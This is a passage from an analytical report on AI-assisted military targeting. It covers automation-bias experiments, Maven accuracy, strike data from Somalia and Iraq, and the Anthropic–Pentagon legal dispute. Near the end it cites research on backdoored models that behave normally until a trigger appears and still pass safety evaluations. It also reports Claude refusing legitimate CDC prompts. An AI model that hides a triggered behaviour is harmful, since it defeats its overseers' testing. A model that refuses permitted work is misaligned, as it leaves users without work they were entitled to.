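| Israel, official rules | Intelligence officer approves the target; commander approves the strike | Independent analysis of the target; civilian harm for each strike | None published | Detailed official account, without data |
| Israel, junior targets in late 2023 | Officers in intelligence and targeting rooms | That the person was male; civilian deaths within a fixed limit | About 20 seconds for identity | One officer for the time, several for the check; the IDF denies it |
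| Ukraine | Analyst or operator confirms; unit commander decides | That the object is an enemy target | None published | Official descriptions of the software |
| United Kingdom | Commander, within limits set by ministers | Lawfulness and expected civilian harm | None published | Public policy; little on practice |
| NATO | Operational commander, within limits agreed by members | Agreed target types and the law; countries may withhold their forces | None published | Public principles; nothing on reviews in Maven |

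## Do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

In the experiments described here, people resisted a machine's wrong advice from about 20% to more than 90% of the time. They did best when they could compare the advice with their own evidence. The participants were students, members of the public, military cadets and doctors. None of the experiments tested serving targeting officers on targets nominated by a language model.

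### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest in subject to targeting. Participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with half of the first answers, whether or not they were right.

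The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, who reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. The second experiment had 423 American adults, who took part online and reversed their answer in 67.3 percent of disagreements. Their accuracy fell from 65 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanoid robot with a voice and a face, so the effect could easily occur with ordinary office software.

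It made sense for the participants to defer to a partner that seemed competent. They had rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, and they had nothing to check once the symbol had gone. The robot did warn them that it could make mistakes, but they had no way to discover that it was guessing. They also seem to have taken the task seriously, since they were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not try to copy military procedure. A targeting officer can usually look at the photograph again, but may still be unable to tell what the building is.

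In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

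Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This rate seems much lower than in the drone experiment partly because the advice agreed with participants about half the time, and people rarely change an answer that someone has just endorsed. When the advice contradicted them, they probably changed their answers a little under half the time. Some of those changes were corrections, so the figure measures how much advice influences people, and only indirectly whether they catch errors.

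People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after its advice, with about a 25 percent chance, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. People who were better at the task were also less likely to switch. Participants who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got them all wrong.

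### Military cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gave the cadets an 8.3 percent chance of following it and the public an 18.2 percent chance. (The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9 percent, which are lower because they count rounds with correct advice too.)

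The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, with 77 percent accuracy in practice against 52 percent. Adjusting for both differences did not eliminate the gap in resisting wrong advice. But the cadets were volunteers, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which time chatbots became familiar. The study is good evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice better, but weaker evidence that military training was the reason.

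The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make this mistake much more common than following wrong advice, but the figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. A cadet who kept that answer may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

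*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which 62 American cadets got to know either a robot or a human adviser well over three months of work in a simulated command centre. The cadets then had to choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 48 percent of cadets changed their answer. The robot was as persuasive as the human. Of the 30 cadets who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser argued for protecting civilians.

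Neither answer is correct, so the study did not test whether people catch mistakes. It also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so it is unclear how many people would have wavered anyway. Still, a commander must make a similar judgement when deciding whether expected civilian harm is excessive, and a photograph cannot show that a recommendation about this is wrong.

### Checking a language model's answers

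In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first of three experiments, people got about 46 percent of the puzzles right without the chatbot, 71 percent when it gave correct answers, and 31 percent when it gave wrong ones. Participants who opened the chat followed about 80 percent of its wrong answers, Shaw told PsyPost in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Participants mostly didn't check the chatbot's answers, although the puzzles contained all the information they needed to do so.

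Doctors are a better comparison with targeting staff, because they have professional training and often work from incomplete evidence. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice shown to one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not prevent it.

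The most useful experiment for understanding human review in targeting comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

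In 48 cases the physician had been right and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them, or 65 percent. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the convincing sources at random, so the wrong answers that came with them may have been on harder questions. But the result makes sense, because good doctors change their minds when they see evidence. The danger for targeting is that a source can be real and relevant but out of date, like the database entry for the school at Minab.

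The same experiment measured the opposite failure, in which a physician doesn't accept a correct answer from the model. In 171 cases the physician had been wrong and the model was right, and in 61 of these (36 percent) the physician did not adopt the model's answer. A reviewer who behaved this way with target files would reject some real targets, and might also dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school, with much worse results.

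Some medical trials found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined tissue with an AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign in doctors' notes that they had copied a language model's assessment, but it does not show how many errors the doctors would have caught. Doctors in both trials also had evidence besides the machine's opinion, because they could examine the tissue or talk to the patient.

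### Do explanations, confidence labels or judging first help?

There is only poor evidence that reviewers catch more mistakes when software explains its recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation usually draws on the same data as the recommendation, so it gives a reviewer no independent evidence to check.

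Sources are more useful because a reviewer can read them and notice when they don't support a claim. Chanda's physicians did this well. But a citation doesn't show whether other evidence contradicts the source.

Labels describing a system's reliability can change how people respond to its advice. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the labels in the experiment were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so responding to them did not make the cadets more accurate. Real labels would help if they described performance on the task at hand.

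Asking people to judge before they see the machine's answer is not enough either. Participants in the drone experiment, the aircraft experiments and Chanda's study all answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' overall diagnostic performance whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but performance can improve even if doctors miss many of the AI's errors. Holbrook and colleagues cite more encouraging work on "cognitive forcing", or software designed to make people think, for example by having them deliberate before the advice appears or ask for it themselves. Such methods reduced overreliance in one experiment, but the task was planning healthy meals.

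In targeting, judging first would mean showing an officer the images and original reports before the software's label, "barracks". This takes longer, and an officer may need the nomination to know where to look. But it would leave a record of the officer's first opinion, which a command could later compare with the software's recommendation to see which had been right when they differed.

### Patriot and Aegis

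An organisation can make its people more or less willing to question a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown's CSET, shows this by comparing two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, identify threats, and can fire without human input while an operator watches and can stop them. The two services organise the human role quite differently.

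Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. In some of that war's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person formally approved the attack without catching that the aircraft had been wrongly identified.

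The crews also had to pick out very rare targets. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days of combat, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. Even a very low rate of false alarms would have put many friendly aircraft at risk.

Breaking Defense reports that Patriot shot down the F-18 even after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in charge. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years of Patriot experience, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

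The Navy encouraged its Aegis crews to be more sceptical of their equipment. Several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty.

But people can also be wrong when they overrule a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to the CSET paper, Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack. Using the correct information from Aegis would have prevented the shootdown.

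The Navy's manual dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it doesn't show how that crew trained, and a handful of accidents can't establish which service's approach was safer. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the same accidents were caused instead by the gap between the people who use military software and the contractors who develop it. Both explanations could be partly right, since even a sceptical operator needs a display that makes the important facts easy to see.

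### What reviewers need

Access to independent information probably matters most in catching a machine's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a machine more as its answers become harder to check. Participants in the drone experiment had only their memory to rely on and did badly. The West Point cadets, who could look at the aircraft, and the pathologists, who could look at the tissue, did much better. For someone reviewing a target file, the equivalent would be evidence that the model had not used.

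Reviewers also need time to use that information. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which combined tighter time limits with better-hidden aircraft, people switched about three percentage points more often. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer. Militaries buy this software largely for its speed, but they may have to give up some of that speed to improve accuracy.

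We can learn little from experiments about reviewers' authority to refuse, because participants could reject advice without annoying anyone. Kahn and colleagues point out that official procedures can tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the organisation is at fault. Israeli officers described instructions of this kind for Lavender's lists. In 1999 an intelligence officer twice raised doubts about the target in Belgrade, and the strike still went ahead. A reviewer with authority to refuse could keep a target off the list until someone had resolved the doubts.

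Feedback on past errors is important because a run of correct answers makes people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

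A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, likewise found that people make more of these mistakes with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. As language models improve, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, but fewer errors could still get through. If false nominations fell from 50 in every hundred to 5, and the share that reviewers caught fell from 80 percent to 40, the number getting through would fall from ten to three. A command could keep reviewers alert by slipping files with known errors into training exercises and telling them afterwards which ones they missed.

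There is less evidence on workload, since none of these experiments asked people to review hundreds of files in a shift. But investigating a doubt takes longer than agreeing. If a team has just enough reviewers to handle files that take an average amount of time, nobody will be free to spend two hours on an unusual one.

### How far do these results apply to targeting staff?

Trained staff would probably do better than the participants in the drone experiment because they know more about the subject, can usually consult more evidence, and work with colleagues who may notice a mistake. Real stakes should also make them more careful, though perhaps not careful enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study whose model was chosen because it was usually wrong. People without the model got 27 percent of the questions right, while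 people with it got 9 percent. Paying people who had the model to be accurate raised their score only to 16 percent. Being paid for accuracy is very different from being responsible for someone's life, but the result suggests that motivation alone is not enough to make people catch a model's mistakes.

Reviewers in most targeting work would probably make more errors than the West Point cadets, who had a simple rule and a picture that contained the answer. An officer with a file about a building may have neither, and may also have a commander waiting for the list. Chanda's physicians seem a better guide, because they were professionals judging a fluent answer with real sources. Their 65 percent resistance to wrong answers falls between the 80 and 30 percent assumed for the hypothetical reviewers in the earlier calculation. The comparison is rough because the physicians had already reached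 a right answer of their own, and a hurried reviewer may not have done so.

The military could measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by testing its own staff on files with known errors. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was even monitoring how AI affected its users. A former senior official who had worked on AI for combat said the urgency of deploying the models may have kept the Pentagon from putting such checks in place.

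## Is AI-assisted targeting more accurate than human targeting alone?

Reviewers miss some of a machine's mistakes, but people also make mistakes when they choose targets without one. An error rate therefore counts against a model only if people would do better without it. Suppose that 6 percent of the targets on a list prepared with AI are wrong. The software is doing harm if the same staff, with the same intelligence and deadline, would have got 3 percent wrong on their own, but refusing to use it would lead to more mistaken strikes if they would have got 12 percent wrong. Amodei makes this kind of comparison when he holds autonomous weapons to the standard of trained troops' judgement.

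Answering this question requires comparing analysts' accuracy with and without the software, because even a poor detector can show an analyst where to look. In the Army's 2021 test, algorithms that were right less than half the time seem to have made analysts more accurate. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison using language models and real targets.

### What could AI do better than people?

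Drones and satellites record far more than analysts can watch, so people miss many things. They also miss things in the footage they do watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, retells an episode from a live American raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

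People also get tired, forget things and misread instruments under stress, as the crew of the USS Vincennes seem to have done. One member of the Maven team, who witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". Another blamed the resistance at Google for the deaths of ten civilians in a drone strike that the American military carried out without Maven during the withdrawal from Kabul. He argued that the civilians would have lived if the drones' cameras had had AI sooner.

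Both men worked on the software, and neither can show what would have happened if it had been used. A program that marks people and vehicles could save a child nobody had noticed beside a car. It would help much less if everyone saw the car but misjudged the driver.

A more ambitious hope is that combining data will reveal civilians whom no single source shows. A drone might film an empty street for ten minutes, while phone locations and last week's satellite images suggest that families live there. Maven's map can also outline schools and hospitals if the underlying list is right, but at Minab it was wrong. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies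 existing tasks "can speed up that type of error". The software could probably reduce harm, but only if militaries ask for features designed to do so.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The best published result for AI comes from a series of Air Force experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers build planning tools in a sprint, and the Air Force compares the tools with military staff on invented problems.

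After the first experiment, in the spring of 2025, the Air Force said that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. The second, that summer, was about matching weapons to targets. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Her account is upbeat, and she works in public affairs for the wing that includes the host squadron.

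Major General Robert Claude was more cautious. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him saying that the machine produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while humans produced three in about 16 minutes. But he added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that relies on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A tired reviewer could easily miss such an error. The general blamed the two-week sprint, which left no time to build in checks.

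The two accounts are compatible if the plans people made also had faults. Henley mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and says a single adjustment would have raised that rate above 90 percent. At 70 percent, a batch of 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, far more than anyone could find by hand in an hour.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that the best tool's plans showed "97% viability and tactical validity", while 48 percent of the plans people made were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

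Henley does not define either term. In ordinary military usage, a viable plan is one the available forces could carry out, and a tactically valid one would presumably also make sense against the enemy. The Air Force itself evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither publication names the evaluators, gives the number of plans, or says whether the evaluators knew which plans came from a machine.

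The 97 percent is also the score of the best tool. Six companies and one in-house team took part, and the Air Force has not published the other scores. Comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance favours the machines.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several more reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, put them under pressure and given them an hour. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of briefing documents, which they often forgot or misremembered. The software received the same documents, but the company with the winning tool had first cleaned up all the data and converted the written guidance into a form its program could use. Staff with a well-organised reference sheet might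 also have done better.

The result still has some value despite these conditions, because wars do present tired people with unfamiliar problems, and a program that stores every missile's range has an advantage. One participant described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, although it is unclear from the accounts which tools used language models. He also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

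The trials assumed that the targets had been correctly identified, which is their main limitation as evidence about targeting accuracy. In the second trial, the tools chose a weapon for "an identified target". A good plan to strike a building labelled a barracks would have scored well even if the building was really a school.

The Air Force ran another experiment in May 2026. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes software that measured crews first without the companies' tools and then with them. That comparison is needed to tell whether the tools improve accuracy, but she gives no accuracy figures.

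### Soldiers, Maven and tanks

In 2024 figures from Bloomberg, people identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven's computer vision. Snow halved the software's rate, according to the same report, which York (2024) relays in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*.

Software might still find more tanks than people working alone, even though people identified 84 percent of tanks and the software only 60 percent, because software can scan more footage. If soldiers had time to watch only a tenth of the footage, they would find about 8 of every 100 tanks filmed, while software that scanned all of it would find 60. The software might also mistake many tractors for tanks, but the published figures don't include how often either people or software made that error. It would be sensible to let software search and people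 identify what it finds, as analysts did in the Army's test.

A detector's accuracy also depends on where it is used. A Defense One report reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017) says that in Maven's first trial, in the Middle East, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. After just over a week and a few updates, the rate rose to around 80 percent. But the accuracy of the first generation of models could fall below 30 percent in new terrain, and sometimes below 10 percent.

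Since the comparison with soldiers, vision software has almost certainly improved, Maven has come to draw on more kinds of data, and language models have begun summarising its detections. The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to the system the military used in Iran. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the software is now as accurate as soldiers, or how well it works in snow.

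### Somalia before and after Maven

Trials measure plans and labels, whereas civilians care about what happens when the bombs fall. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The analysis compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts:

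| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the larger number of strikes would have raised the toll even at the earlier rate. At 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

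The rise in harm per strike is uncertain because the counts are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The counts also depend on reports from witnesses and local media, and many strikes in the country happen far from either.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one, even without AI.

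Policy strongly affects the number of strikes. The United States carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, after Trump had loosened the rules again, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). That was more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined. Maven had reached Somalia years earlier, so its introduction can't explain the jump.

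Another reason to doubt that Maven caused the earlier rise is that nobody was using it for some of the period that the analysis counts as "after Maven". According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. It became somewhat helpful later, though more than half of its detections were wrong. Because the software was disconnected for part of the period, the analysis is also weaker evidence that AI failed to protect civilians.

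Shabibi, the reporter behind the analysis, claims that there is no evidence for the promised reduction in harm, and the Somali data support that. He doesn't claim to have proved that AI was the cause. He acknowledges the other factors and calls a firm conclusion about AI's role "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply contains no figures.

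*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) also describes a strike in which better detection may have led to a worse outcome. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but people misjudged who was in it, and the three men might not have been attacked without the detection.

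### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The military cannot tell whether AI makes strikes more accurate without knowing which strikes used it. A case from Iraq suggests that the military often does not know.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was a few metres away, according to his family. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg.

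The military took more than a year to settle its account of the casualties. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an article from The Independent reposted by Newswav, says the military reported in late 2024 that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. In July 2025, the military confirmed the death of one man. By then, a general had sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

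Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports two replies from a military spokesperson to journalists who asked whether AI had caused the error. The spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. The second statement makes the first much less informative. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they don't examine the technology behind the choice of target.

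Al-Rawi's death may have been the first that any military has acknowledged from an AI-assisted strike, but it is not evidence that a computer made a mistake. If the car was a legitimate target, the identification was correct and the error was failing to notice or allow for a man standing nearby. The public record doesn't establish whether that is what happened.

Keeping better records should be feasible. In 2025, the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency used AI so often that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure stayed in the target file until after the strike, investigators could compare the results of strikes with and without AI. They would still have to compare similar targets, since staff may use AI most when they are short of time and the risk of error is already high.

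The United States now keeps and shares fewer of the records needed to compare the accuracy of AI-assisted and human-only targeting. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database. Hudson notes that Maven supported nearly all the American strikes in Iran. There may therefore be almost no strikes there without AI support to compare them with.

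### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

Even if AI makes each strike more accurate, it can increase the total harm by increasing the number of strikes. A staff that strikes 100 targets a day and gets 10 percent wrong hits 10 wrong targets. If software halves the error rate but triples the pace, the staff hits 15. CSIS attributes a tenfold increase in pace to Maven on the first day in Iran. With an increase that large, the error rate would have to fall by 90 percent to keep the daily number of wrong strikes the same.

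Strikes on correctly identified targets also kill civilians, so ten times as many such strikes in a city will usually kill more civilians.

Total harm over a war depends on what commanders do with the extra capacity. If they have a fixed list of 1,000 targets and will eventually strike every one, better accuracy means fewer deaths. If they use the time saved to look for more targets, the later ones are likely to be less important and less certain. The testimony from Gaza points to the second possibility, since Israeli officers described lowering Lavender's threshold on days when they ran short of targets. Checking may also suffer as the pace rises. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to verify information is eroding in the American system. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, the Norwegian Refugee Council's McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) likewise warn that AI can generate targets faster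 than people can validate them.

Faster targeting could spare many civilians if it shortened wars, but the war in Iran doesn't support the idea that the additional strikes saved civilian lives. In late November 2026, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iranian forces were still attacking American troops and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war might have gone on just as long with slower software, and one war can't show that faster targeting never brings an earlier peace.

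## Who should decide when a model is accurate enough for lethal use?

No public American rule appears to set out how accurate a language model must be before staff may use it to help choose targets. Setting such a figure requires measuring how often the model and its reviewers get a target wrong, which is technical work, and deciding how many wrong strikes are acceptable in return for what the software adds. Engineers cannot settle that second question by calculation, because no formula can determine whether, for example, 130 wrong strikes out of 13,000 would be too many.

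Anthropic and the Pentagon each claimed part of this decision in February, and in practice the military now makes most of it. Legislatures, courts and international negotiators could also take part. The most defensible arrangement is probably for a legislature to require an accuracy standard and pay for independent testing, for the military to apply the standard, and for suppliers to disclose known faults and stay free to refuse a sale.

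### The supplier

A supplier has seen its model fail more often than anyone else has. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Judge Rita Lin quotes the email in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), her ruling on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Outsiders can't easily get the same knowledge. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a model's behaviour is hard to verify even with full access to the finished model, so buyers also need to know how the developer trained it.

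But the supplier is unelected, cannot see what the military does with the model on classified networks, and earns money from the sale. If it has the authority to decide when a model is reliable enough for a weapon, it could approve one too early. CNAS points out that competition gives developers little reason to divert staff and computing power to problems that customers haven't noticed yet.

A supplier can enforce its limits mainly through contracts and technical controls, but neither works very well on a classified network. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". The company could not read the military's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring tool cannot block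 anything. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from somebody else, and could then have sued or withheld the next model.

The other way is to train the model to refuse. A trained refusal stays with the model wherever it is deployed and needs no connection to the company. But the model has only the text and images it receives. If someone asks it to pick the missile launchers out of a list of 40 vehicles, the request may not reveal whether the answer will go to an analyst or straight to a drone, so a refusal broad enough to block the drone's use would also block the analyst's.

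Models also refuse things they should do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Such refusals delay work in a public-health office, but they could lead to deaths in an air-defence unit. According to Lawfare, the government told the court it was worried about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products.

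Lin was unimpressed by this sort of worry. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, and the government did not explain in the record why those tests would miss a hidden bias. However, CNAS describes an experiment that shows how standard safety evaluations can miss one. Anthropic's own researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and the models passed. The hidden bias the Pentagon fears is therefore technically possible, but nobody has produced evidence of such a trigger in Claude.

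### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the Pentagon had broken the law when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The 2010 statute in her case lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, as Gary Marcus had said in much the same terms in March. That left distrust of the company, and Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that they had denied it a fair process. Two days after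 the memo's date, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract talks, "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with his warning.

Lin ruled that the Pentagon cannot label an AI vendor a saboteur for disagreeing with it, but she wrote that it remains free to choose its vendor. The ruling did not give the supplier a say in how the military fights.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result by two votes to one. It reviewed the same decision under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which read the law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so as to deny its function.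 According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, Katsas took "manipulate" to mean only skilful control, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does", so the company's good intentions were irrelevant.

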